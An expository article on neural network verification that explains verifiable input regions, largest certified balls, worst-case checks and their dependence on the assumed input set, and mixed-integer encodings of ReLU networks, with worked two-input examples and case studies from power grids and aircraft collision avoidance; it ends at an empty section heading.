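# Verifiable input regions for neural networks: finding the largest certified ball and covering the safe input space

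## What is a verifiable input region?

A verifiable input region is a set of inputs on which a neural network provably meets a stated requirement. The requirement might be that an image classifier gives the right label, or that a network advising pilots never recommends a turn towards another aircraft. Establishing this takes a proof that covers the whole region at once, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points and testing checks them one at a time.

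Researchers in neural network verification, the field that produces such proofs, usually start from a region chosen in advance and check whether the network behaves as required on it. Fewer researchers search for the region itself, to find out how large a set of inputs they can prove safe and where that set lies. Both kinds of work use the same few definitions.

### Networks, margins and adversarial points

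Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU network passes a list of numbers x, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, through layers of neurons. Each neuron in layer i computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant. For the whole layer, this is zⁱ = Wⁱẑⁱ⁻¹ + βⁱ. Each neuron then replaces a negative result with zero, so the layer's output is ẑⁱ = ReLU(zⁱ) = max(zⁱ, 0). The last layer skips that step, so the network's output can have either sign.

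A neuron is "on" if its sum is positive, in which case it outputs the sum, and "off" otherwise, in which case it outputs zero. On any set of inputs where no neuron switches between on and off, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so it is linear. These sets are the network's linear regions. Each is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, which in two dimensions is a polygon.

The requirement must also be expressed as a number, using a margin function f that is positive at an input x exactly when the network meets the requirement there. For a classifier, f can be the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. For a network that predicts the flow on a power line, it can be the line's limit minus the predicted flow. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, add the margin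 to the network as a layer with a single output, so f can be treated as the network itself. By convention, f(x) = 0 counts as a failure here, while Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, count it as meeting the requirement.

The input domain D is the set of all inputs considered possible. For images, *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) takes D to be the unit hypercube, where each pixel lies between 0 and 1. An adversarial point is any input in D with f(x) ≤ 0, and it need not be close to any particular input. Machine learning researchers often use "adversarial example" more narrowly, for an ordinary input plus a small change that flips the answer. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) uses the term in the wider sense, for any valid input that violates the safety property.

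The verifiable region C = {x in D : f(x) > 0} contains every point in D that is not adversarial. It is the preimage of the acceptable outputs, meaning all the inputs in D that the network maps into the acceptable set.

### A network with two inputs

A very small network makes these sets visible. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and the margin

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), on the domain D = [0, 3] × [0, 3].

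No input in D is negative, so ReLU(x₁) is simply x₁. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second neuron is off and f = 1 − x₁. If x₁ > x₂, the second neuron is on and f = 1 − x₁ + (x₁ − x₂) = 1 − x₂. In both cases the network subtracts the smaller input from 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − min(x₁, x₂).

The margin is therefore positive whenever at least one input is below 1. The adversarial points are those where both inputs are 1 or more, which form the square [1, 3] × [1, 3]. That square has area 4 and D has area 9, so C has area 5. C is L-shaped, with one arm along the left side of D and the other along the bottom.

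| Point | ReLU(x₁) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | f | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | safe |
| (2, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | safe |
| (1.2, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0 | −0.2 | adversarial |

The diagonal x₁ = x₂ cuts D into two triangular linear regions, each containing half of the L. The L is not convex, so a straight line between two safe points can leave it. For example, the points (0.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 0.5) are both safe with a margin of 0.5, but the margin at their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), is −0.5. Checking only the corners of a shape therefore doesn't prove that the whole shape is safe.

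### Distances and balls

The simplest region to describe is a ball, which contains all points within some radius r of a centre. Its shape depends on how distance is measured, and most papers use one of three measures. The l1 distance is the sum of the differences in each coordinate. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The l∞ (l-infinity) distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. For example, the l1, l2 and l∞ distances from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.2, 1.2) are 1.4, about 0.99 and 0.7 respectively.

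In two dimensions the l1 ball is a diamond, the l2 ball a disc and the l∞ ball a square. In three dimensions they become an octahedron, a sphere and a cube. For the same centre and radius, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, with areas 2r², πr² and 4r², so a radius means little without the distance it refers to. Work on images tends to use l∞, where a radius of 8/255 allows every pixel to change in brightness by up to 8 of its 255 steps at the same time.

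A verified ball is a ball that provably contains no adversarial point. Its radius cannot exceed the centre's robust radius, which is the distance from the centre to the nearest adversarial point. Jordan and colleagues call this distance pointwise robustness.

### The worst-case check and the search for a region

The usual check begins with an assumed input set S, often a ball around an input that the network handles correctly. The verifier then looks for the worst output on that set:

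is min f(x) over all x in S greater than 0?

If S is the square that extends 0.2 in each direction from (0.5, 0.5), the smaller coordinate is at most 0.7 in S. The minimum of f over S is therefore 0.3, so the network passes.

The search for a region fixes only f and D:

which sets lie inside C?

The answer here is a set rather than a yes or no. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) draw the same contrast in *PREMAP* between verifying a network over a given input set and describing its preimage. The two problems are closely related because S passes the worst-case check exactly when S lies inside C. Knowing C would therefore settle the check for every S. A single check covers only one S, and the verdict may change with a different choice.

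*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents two algorithms that build regions from balls. The first searches for a single large ball inside C that touches C's boundary in at least two places. The second collects many balls to fill as much of C as possible.

### What a proof has to deliver

C can be computed exactly for the small network, but this becomes impractical as networks grow. Zhang and colleagues explain that an exact description requires splitting the inputs into linear regions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers therefore approximate C for larger networks, and it matters a great deal whether the approximation lies inside C or contains it.

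An under-approximation is a set that provably lies inside C. For the small network, the strip [0, 0.9] × [0, 3] is an under-approximation because x₁ stays below 1 there. Its area is 2.7, so its coverage, the share of C's volume that it contains, is 2.7/5, or 54%. An over-approximation is a set that contains all of C and possibly other points. The smallest convex set containing the L is the set of points in D with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. Its area is 7, and the 2 units of area outside C contain only adversarial points, such as (1.2, 1.2).

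Only the under-approximation of C is guaranteed to contain no adversarial points. A point in an over-approximation of C may be safe or adversarial, but a point of D outside it is certainly adversarial. If we over-approximate the adversarial set instead, the part of D left uncovered is safe, so it is an under-approximation of C.

A verifier is a program that receives f and S and answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is sound if it never answers "safe" when S contains an adversarial point, and complete if, given enough time, it always answers "safe" or "unsafe". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness is harder because a complete verifier must either produce a violating input or prove that none exists (Soltanalian, 2026, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*). A random search that reports "safe"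 because it found no violation is unsound, however many points it tried.

Many sound verifiers give up completeness for speed. They use bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds layer by layer to get a guaranteed bound on the output. In the simplest version, each neuron gets an interval. On the square around (0.5, 0.5), intervals give f ≥ 1 − 0.7 + 0 = 0.3, which is the true minimum of f on that square.

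If we move the same square to (2, 0.5), x₁ runs from 1.8 to 2.2 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.7. The true minimum is again 0.3. But the first neuron can be as large as 2.2 and the second as small as 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1, so the interval bound is 1 − 2.2 + 1.1 = −0.1. The verifier therefore returns "unknown" even though the whole square is safe. The bound is loose because it uses x₁ = 2.2 in one neuron and x₁ = 1.8 in the other, and no single input has both values.

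*FAME* (2026) explains that such bounds strictly enclose the true values, so they are sound but sometimes too loose to prove a true property. Over-approximating the network's outputs is therefore safe, but over-approximating the set of safe inputs lets adversarial points in.

### Why exact answers are expensive

In exact verification of ReLU networks, deciding whether any input violates the property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed violating input quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) stated the result. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the proof and showed that the problem is this hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. Proving that a whole set is safe is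 the complementary problem, which *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists as co-NP-complete.

The problem is hard because each neuron can be on or off. If every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear and the problem reduces to a linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear terms, which computers solve efficiently). But m neurons have up to 2ᵐ combinations of states, which is more than a billion for 30 neurons. Sälzer and Lange found that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is capped.

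Soltanalian shows why finding a network's largest output is hard by converting logical formulas into networks. Each formula has m clauses, and a clause is true if at least one of its three conditions holds. The corresponding network has one hidden layer with four ReLU neurons per clause, and its largest output over the unit cube is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. A verifier that could always find the largest output quickly could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, which is a standard hard problem. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, adding a little random noise to all the weights does not make the problem easy. The theorem concerns worst-case networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

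Verifying a network is easier when it has few inputs. A network with two inputs and a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has at most 500,501 linear regions, which a computer can check one by one. With ten inputs, it can have more than 10²³, too many to check this way. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that going through the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, under a standard hypothesis about how long logical formulas take to solve.

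In practice, verifiers run under time limits and leave some problems undecided. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the field's yearly contest. The best tool decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 sets safe and finding counterexamples for 1,182, which left about 6% without a correct answer. A deliberately simple entry searches for a violation and then tries two forms of bound propagation, the second tighter than the first. It doesn't split the problem into cases and proved only 544 sets safe, so splitting is worth the extra computation.

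The networks in the contest range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some problems for the largest network allow only a single pixel to vary. Vision transformers are hard to verify, and those in the contest have only two or three layers because their designers cut them down to make the task feasible. Although the contest problems suit the tools to some degree, one benchmark includes cases that the winning verifier could not settle in 1,000 seconds each. A search for a large safe region may need many such computations, one for every ball it tries.

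## Why do worst-case output checks depend on the assumed input space?

A worst-case check finds the lowest value of the margin f on the assumed input set S, so its result depends on S as well as on the network. Suppose we enlarge S to a set S′ that contains it. The minimisation over S′ can still use every point of S, along with some new ones, so

min f over S′ ≤ min f over S.

Enlarging the input set from S to S′ can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. A network that passes on S′ therefore also passes on S, but a pass on S gives no information about inputs outside S. A failure on S′ may come entirely from the added points, which may never occur in use.

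For the small network with f = 1 − min(x₁, x₂), the result of a worst-case check can easily change with the assumed input space. On a box [0, a] × [0, b], the largest value of min(x₁, x₂) is min(a, b), so the minimum of f is 1 − min(a, b).

| S | Area | Minimum of f | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1.2] × [0, 1.2] | 1.44 | −0.2 | fails |
| [0, 1.2] × [0, 0.9] | 1.08 | 0.1 | passes |
| [0, 3] × [0, 0.9] | 2.7 | 0.1 | passes |

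Lowering the limit on x₂ from 1.2 to 0.9 turns a failure into a pass. The third set is almost twice as large as the first and still passes, so the size of S doesn't determine the result either. In the first set, the adversarial points fill only the corner [1, 1.2] × [1, 1.2], which is less than 3% of the area. If x₂ comes from a sensor that never reads above 0.9, those points never occur and the failure is harmless. If the sensor sometimes reads 1.1, the sets in the other two rows pass but don't include every input the network will receive. Analyzing the network alone can't show which case applies, because that depends on the sensor.

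A network can also always pass on a small enough S. The margin of a ReLU network changes continuously, so if f is positive at a point, it stays positive on some small ball around that point. At (0.99, 0.99) the margin is only 0.01, but the network passes on the square that extends 0.005 in each direction. A claim that a network "passed verification" therefore means little unless it describes S.

### A domain without limits

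The search for a largest safe region doesn't use S, but it still needs the input domain D. Suppose D is the whole plane instead of [0, 3] × [0, 3]. When x₁ is negative, the first neuron is off and f is at least 1. Otherwise f = 1 − min(x₁, x₂), as before. The adversarial points are now all points where both inputs are at least 1, which form a quarter-plane with its corner at (1, 1).

For a centre at (−t, 0) with t ≥ 0, the corner (1, 1) lies 1 + t to the right and 1 up, so the l∞ robust radius is 1 + t. With t = 999, for example, the radius is 1,000. There is no largest ball, because moving the centre further left, away from any input of interest, always gives a larger one.

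With D = [0, 3] × [0, 3], no centre in D has an l∞ robust radius above 1. The largest radius also depends on whether the ball may extend past the edge of D. The ball of radius 1 around (0, 0) is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], and only a quarter of it lies in D. If the whole ball must fit inside D, the radius cannot exceed 0.5, because each arm of the L-shaped safe region is 1 wide.

### Plausible inputs for a collision-avoidance network

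In many applications it is easy to set limits on each input separately but hard to tell which combinations can occur. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *DeepSafe* with a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its output is either "clear of conflict" or one of four turning advisories (weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right).

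The researchers grouped about 2.7 million inputs with known answers into clusters and ran the Reluplex verifier on the 40 densest. They proved 18 clusters safe and found adversarial points in 6. For 12 others, some or all of the searches ran out of time.

Gopinath and colleagues then consulted the network's developers, since a point can violate the formal requirement without being a real mistake. The developers suggested that an adversarial point was likely to be valid if it had the same heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. The researchers therefore searched each of the 6 clusters again on two two-dimensional slices, where only the distance and direction of the other aircraft could vary. One slice fixed the heading and speeds at the values of the cluster's centre, and the other fixed them at the combination that occurred most often in the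 cluster.

In 2 of the 6 clusters, no adversarial points remained on either plane. Some remained in the other 4, and the experts accepted them as valid but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

The network was the same in both rounds, so the verdict changed in those 2 clusters only because the input set was smaller. However, the second search covered only two flat slices of each five-dimensional cluster, and a cluster can contain other combinations of heading and speed that also occur in the data. The result rules out adversarial points on those slices, but not across all plausible inputs.

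### Certified range and training range

A certified region can also be larger than the range of inputs a network was trained on. Chehade and colleagues trained a network on a standard nine-node test model of a power grid. The network's inputs are the demands at three nodes, in megawatts (MW), and its outputs are the amounts that three generators should produce. To make the training data, they varied the loads by 10% around (125, 90, 100) to get 1,000 demand patterns, then solved the dispatch problem (finding the cheapest generation that meets demand) for each one. They then located the nearest adversarial point and found that the largest certified l∞ ball around this centre has a radius of 16.24 MW.

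| Load | Training range (MW) | Certified range (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 112.5 to 137.5 | 108.76 to 141.24 |
| Second | 81 to 99 | 73.76 to 106.24 |
| Third | 90 to 110 | 83.76 to 116.24 |

The certified cube extends beyond the training range on every side and has 3.8 times its volume, so about 74% of the certified inputs have at least one load outside that range.

The certificate is still valid there, because the proof uses the network's weights and not its training data. For every demand in the cube, the three outputs stay within the generators' physical limits of 30 to 100 MW for the first and third generators and 60 to 200 MW for the second. The requirement covers only these limits, not whether the outputs meet the demand or do so in the cheapest way.

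A network that always answered (65, 130, 65), for example, would satisfy the generator limits for every possible demand, so its verified ball could be as large as we liked. But its answers add up to 260 MW, 55 MW short of the 315 MW needed at the centre. A large verified ball is therefore no sign of accuracy unless accuracy is part of f. We also have less reason to expect accurate answers outside the training range, and test samples drawn from inside that range would not reveal errors outside it. Gopinath and colleagues describe a related danger for classifiers. If the training data are unrepresentative, a region may pass because the network gives the expected label throughout, even though that label is wrong for some of the inputs.

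The requirement can include accuracy, but this makes the problem harder. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) added the conditions that define the true optimum to the optimisation problem, so that they could search for the load pattern on which a network's answer was furthest from that optimum. On a nine-node grid the largest error was 1.4% of a generator's range, averaged over five trained networks, but on a 39-node grid it was 64.4%. On their two largest grids, with 162 and 300 nodes, the computation did not finish within three hours.

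### Shrinking the input set

Venzke and colleagues chose S on physical grounds, letting each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They left out higher loads because the dispatch problem then often had no solution, which in practice would mean cutting off some customers.

Venzke and colleagues' nine-node grid has a maximum total load of 315 MW, which equals the total load at the centre of Chehade and colleagues' certified cube. If the individual loads also match, that centre is the top corner of Venzke and colleagues' input set S, and only an eighth of the cube lies inside S. The two input sets would then overlap only partly, although both are reasonable choices for what appears to be the same grid.

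Within the assumed input space S, proofs found much larger violations than sampling did. On a grid with 118 nodes, the worst violation of a generator limit among 100,000 sampled load patterns was 149.4 MW, while the proven worst case was 997.8 MW. The worst inputs lay on the boundary of S.

Without retraining the networks, Venzke and colleagues repeated the check on a smaller input set, in which each load varied between 60% + δ and 100% − δ of its maximum. With δ at 8 percentage points, all the worst-case figures on the three grids they tested fell below 20% of their original values. They therefore recommend training a network on a wider range of inputs than it will face in use. Chehade and colleagues' certificate instead covers a wider range than the network was trained on.

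The worst-case figures had to fall or stay level as the input set shrank, since each smaller set lies inside the larger one. How fast they fell is more informative, but shrinking the set also narrows the guarantee. Cutting each load's range from 40 to 24 percentage points leaves 60% of its width. The 118-node grid has 99 loads, so the smaller box keeps 0.6⁹⁹ of the original volume, or about 10⁻²². Volume is a crude measure because real load patterns are not spread evenly over the box, but the guarantee still covers far fewer combinations than the modest cut to each load suggests.

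In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a more realistic, nonlinear model of power flow and grids of up to 793 nodes. They generated training loads that tend to rise and fall together, as real demand does, but their S again lets every load vary independently. It therefore includes patterns that real demand would rarely produce, such as half the loads at 60% and half at 100%.

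Giraud and colleagues compared "power" networks, which predict the generators' settings directly, with "voltage" networks, which predict the voltage at every node. The other quantities follow from the voltages by nonlinear formulas. As the input set S shrank, nearly all of the power networks' certified violations approached zero, and none stayed above 5% of its original size. The voltage networks' certified violations remained large even on extremely small input sets. Giraud and colleagues attribute this to the verifier, which cannot compute tight enough bounds on the nonlinear formulas in the time allowed. An incomplete verifier may therefore fail to prove a network safe because of an input that never occurs, a real fault or the verifier itself, and shrinking S is certain to remove only the first of these causes.

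### Input sets made by another network

Boxes and balls describe realistic camera images poorly. A box covering all possible pixel values contains almost nothing but images that look like noise, and a small ball around one photograph leaves out the same scene in different light. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, objects that the usual check establishes robustness only around a finite set of examples, and proposes using a generative model to specify a much larger and more representative set.

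A generative model is a network g that turns a short list of numbers z into an input such as an image. If z ranges over a box Z, the set of inputs to verify is S = g(Z). The check then becomes

is f(g(z)) greater than 0 for all z in Z?

Since g followed by f is itself a network, an ordinary verifier that supports the operations in g can run on the box Z.

For the small network, suppose that a single quantity z between 0 and 1.5 determines both inputs, with x₁ = z and x₂ = 1.5 − z. The smaller input is then at most 0.75, so f is at least 0.25 and the network passes. The smallest box containing these inputs is [0, 1.5] × [0, 1.5], where the minimum of f is −0.5. The box fails because it contains combinations that the generator never produces. But the pass covers only inputs that the generator can produce. If the real inputs sometimes add up to 2.1, the adversarial point (1.05, 1.05) can occur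 even though it lies outside g(Z).

*Generate and Verify* (2020) applies this idea by placing a decoder in front of a vision network. The decoder produces 16 × 16 images from meaningful quantities, so the verifier covers infinitely many images at once. For changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as different lighting, *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) learns the set of possible changes from data and measures how well the learned set fits.

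*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) verifies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from images of the runway. The study trains a generator to produce such images from the aircraft's position and random numbers, and the guarantees cover only images the generator can produce. To check for gaps, the study measures the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make. This can reveal training images that the generator misses, but not real conditions missing from the training images.

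The random numbers also have no physical meaning, and nobody knows how far they should range. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that researchers set wide limits on them to be cautious, so the verifier has to cover many more images than the system ever produces.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace the random numbers with a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with its own interval. Z is then a box of conditions that a person can read and dispute. They tested their verification procedure on an emergency braking system. With an older generator that produces greyscale images, the procedure reached a verdict for every starting state, whereas the best previous verifier had left 38% undecided. With their own generator and colour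 images, it reached a verdict for more than 80%. They acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the generator represents it accurately.

### Paraphrases as an input set

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, build input sets from paraphrases to verify components of language models. Inside a language model, each word or part of a word is a list of numbers, 768 in GPT-2. To interpret these numbers, researchers use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs them from a small number of features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff prove an upper bound on the reconstruction error in any of the 768 numbers.

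For each sentence, they run a set of paraphrases through the language model and record the list of 768 numbers for one target word each time. S is the smallest box containing all these lists. They prefer a separate S for each sentence because it follows the inputs on which the model actually operates. At layer 6 of GPT-2, half of the 200 test sentences have boxes with a radius above 0.69, and the largest radius is 7.95.

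They also tried the more common approach of using one radius for all sentences and all 768 numbers. The table shows the median certified bound for the original autoencoder.

| Radius of S | Median bound on the reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.98 |
| 0.05 | 67.71 |
| 0.1 | 320.36 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 |

A radius 50 times as large gives a bound more than 4,600 times as large. Some of this growth probably comes from the verifier, whose bounds loosen as S grows, so the true errors may rise more slowly.

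The shape of S also matters. After retraining the autoencoder with a method designed to make verification easier, Ladner and Althoff obtained a median bound of 18,102 for cubes of radius 0.5. With the same training method, the median bound for the paraphrase boxes was 50.5, even though most of those boxes have a larger radius. This is probably because a paraphrase changes a few of the 768 numbers a lot and the rest only slightly, so its box is narrow in most directions, while a cube is equally wide in all of them.

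These sets come from a sample of paraphrases, so a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the bound doesn't apply. The results for separate layers also don't yet combine into a guarantee for the whole model. That would require the outputs of each layer's set to fit inside the next layer's set, and the current sets are about five times too small at layer 6.

### Fixing the set in advance

Despite these difficulties, there are good reasons to choose S first and then check the network. One is that it allows tools to be compared on the same problem. In the yearly verification contest that Ladner and colleagues describe, every tool receives the same network, input set, requirement and time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagree, a valid counterexample shows which is right, but only if both analysed exactly the same S.

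Even a rounding allowance can break this condition. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that fell outside the specified limits by no more than a small tolerance. Take the small network on S = [0, 1.2] × [0, 0.99995], where the minimum of f is 0.00005 and the network passes. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, the point (1.1, 1.00005) would count as a counterexample, so "safe" and "unsafe" could both be correct answers. Since 2026, the inputs of a counterexample have had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers still allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the network's outputs, but they cannot use a counterexample that needs it to penalise a tool that answered "safe".

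A fixed S also lets the user know which inputs the guarantee covers. The operator of a power grid can check whether every load is between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and switch to a conventional solver if any load falls outside that range. Requiring the developer to state S before the check also makes it harder to quietly shrink the set until the network passes. A region found by searching doesn't automatically provide either benefit. It lies where the network happens to do well, which may not be where the user needs it, and two networks will generally have different regions.

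Chehade and colleagues object that a fixed S can make the robust region look larger or smaller than it is. The check doesn't show how much further S could extend after a pass, or how much of S is safe after a failure. This matters most when S is set by convention, such as a standard change in pixel brightness, and has no link to the inputs the network will receive.

A single search can give the results of many fixed checks. On Chehade and colleagues' nine-node grid, any S in which the loads vary by up to 12.9% around the centre fits inside the certified cube, so the network passes. The nearest adversarial point differs from the centre by at most 16.24 MW in each load. Any S in which the loads vary by 18.1% or more therefore contains that point, and the network fails. If the loads vary by between 12.9% and 18.1%, S extends beyond the cube but may not contain the adversarial point, so it needs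 a separate check.

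## How does the nearest adversarial point give the largest ball?

The largest safe ball around a point ends at the nearest adversarial point, so finding that point also gives the ball. For a centre c, the problem is to

minimise ‖x − c‖ over all x in D with f(x) ≤ 0.

Here ‖x − c‖ is the distance from c to x in whichever measure we choose, and the network's equations determine f(x). If r is the smallest distance, two short steps prove that r is the largest verified radius:

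- A point of D closer to c than r cannot be adversarial, because the minimum would then be smaller than r.
- A ball with any radius above r contains the nearest adversarial point, so it is not safe.

The verified ball is open, so it excludes its surface, where the nearest adversarial point lies. If D contains no adversarial points, the problem has no solution and all of D is safe.

The worst-case check minimises the margin over inputs x in a set S. The search for the nearest adversarial point instead minimises the distance, with a limit on the margin. Researchers can therefore adapt an optimisation-based verifier for this search by removing the input constraint and making the distance the objective, as *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) had already used such a program to find the largest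 region around an input in which a power-system network's classification stays the same.

The search is usually harder than the check because x can be anywhere in the domain. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports that the nearest-point problem was manageable only for its smaller networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A classifier with ten labels also has nine possible wrong labels. We can solve a separate problem for each, but only the smallest of the nine distances is a safe radius.

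### Turning a ReLU into linear constraints

The distance and the weighted sums are easy to express in a linear program, but ReLU is not linear. A mixed-integer program (MIP) deals with this by giving each neuron a variable a that must be 1 (on) or 0 (off). Suppose that we know lower and upper bounds l and u on the neuron's sum z, with l below zero and u above it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use four constraints to make the output ẑ equal ReLU(z):

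| Constraint | If a = 1 | If a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ẑ ≥ 0 | ẑ ≥ 0 | ẑ ≥ 0 |
| ẑ ≥ z | ẑ ≥ z | ẑ ≥ z |
| ẑ ≤ u·a | ẑ ≤ u (always true) | ẑ ≤ 0 |
| ẑ ≤ z − l(1 − a) | ẑ ≤ z | ẑ ≤ z − l (always true) |
| Together | ẑ = z, with z ≥ 0 | ẑ = 0, with z ≤ 0 |

This is a big-M encoding, named after the large constant M that traditionally switches a constraint off. Here u and −l serve as the constants. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) calls big-M the most widely used encoding for ReLU and stresses that the choice of constants is crucial in practice.

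The constants l and u must be true bounds, because bounds that are too narrow exclude real inputs and the program may then miss the nearest adversarial point. If the bounds are too wide, the answer is still correct but takes longer to find. Tjeng and colleagues measured this slowdown on fixed l∞ balls of radius 0.1 around MNIST images. Replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, raised the average time per image from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes. Tight bounds can also show that a neuron's sum never changes sign in the region, in which case the neuron needs no on/off variable.

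In the small network, the first neuron's sum is x₁, which is never negative in D, so it needs no variable. The second neuron's sum is x₁ − x₂, which lies between −3 and 3. If h is its output, the l∞ problem for c = (0.5, 0.5) is to minimise t subject to:

- 0.5 − t ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5 + t
- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3
- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x₁ − x₂
- h ≤ 3a and h ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 3(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1
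- 1 − x₁ + h ≤ 0

When a = 0, h is 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂, so the last constraint becomes x₁ ≥ 1. Both inputs are then at least 1, so the smallest t is 0.5. When a = 1, h is x₁ − x₂ and x₁ ≥ x₂, so the last constraint becomes x₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest t is again 0.5. The nearest adversarial point is (1, 1) in both cases, so the largest verified ball is the open square where both inputs are between 0 and 1.

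Researchers are still looking for encodings that solvers can handle faster. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses language models to evolve MIP formulations, and its test problems include the l1 nearest-point problem.

### A point found and a radius proved

Any adversarial point gives an upper bound on the safe radius. If we know one at distance 0.7, the safe radius is at most 0.7, but a closer one may exist. To certify a ball, we need a lower bound, which requires a proof that no adversarial point lies within some distance. A MIP solver produces both an upper and a lower bound.

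In the small network the two bounds meet immediately, so a harder example is more useful. Let's reverse the requirement, so that an input is safe only if both coordinates are above 1. The margin is now

g = min(x₁, x₂) − 1 = x₁ − h − 1,

and the L-shaped region becomes the adversarial set. The centre (2.2, 2) is safe, with a margin of 1.

The solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The resulting linear program is quick to solve, but h no longer has to equal ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the centre, for example, a = 0.5 allows h = 1.5, although the real neuron outputs 0.2. The margin would then be 2.2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.3, so the centre counts as adversarial in this program, and the lower bound on the radius is 0.

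The solver then splits the problem on a. With a = 0, an adversarial point must have x₁ ≤ 1, and the smallest distance is 1.2, for example at (1, 2). If we stopped the solver here, it would have found an adversarial point at distance 1.2 but proved only a radius of 0. With a = 1, an adversarial point must have x₂ ≤ 1, and the smallest distance is 1, for example at (2.2, 1). No cases remain, so the safe radius is exactly 1.

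Knowing the point at distance 1.2 also helps with the proof, because the nearest adversarial point can't be further away than that. Limiting the search to this distance keeps x₁ − x₂ between −2 and 2.2 and raises the initial lower bound from 0 to about 0.05. The gain is small here, but in a larger network tighter bounds can determine the states of many neurons.

Search alone can considerably overestimate the safe radius of a trained network. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) took ten MNIST images and, for each of the nine wrong labels, looked for the nearest point that a small network would give that label. They first ran a strong attack, which follows the network's gradients to find adversarial points, and then used the Reluplex verifier to look for closer ones.

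With l∞ distance, 38 of the 90 searches finished. On those, the closest adversarial point the attack found was 0.042 away on average, while the true nearest point was 0.038 away. In many cases the nearest point was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's best, so a ball with the attack's radius would have contained adversarial points.

Tjeng and colleagues found that attacks can also miss adversarial points. For one MNIST network and an l∞ radius of 0.4, a standard attack found adversarial points for 39.2% of the test images, but such points existed for 49.0%, so almost one image in ten passed the attack without being safe. Fast lower bounds can instead underestimate the safe radius. On small MNIST networks, the best l∞ radius that incomplete verifiers could certify was on average less than half the true one.

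MIP solvers measure their progress by the gap between the two bounds, divided by the upper bound. If the best point found is at distance 0.5 and the proved lower bound is 0.3, the gap is 40% and the solver has certified only the radius 0.3. The point found may already be the nearest one. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* explains that a solver sometimes finds the best solution early and spends the remaining time proving that it is optimal.

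The Gurobi solver stops by default when the gap falls below 0.01%, according to Gurobi's *MIPGap*. For a radius of 16.24 MW, this leaves up to 0.0016 MW unproved, so the lower bound should be reported as the verified radius. If the solver runs out of time, its lower bound can still give a valid, smaller ball.

### Replacing the on/off variables

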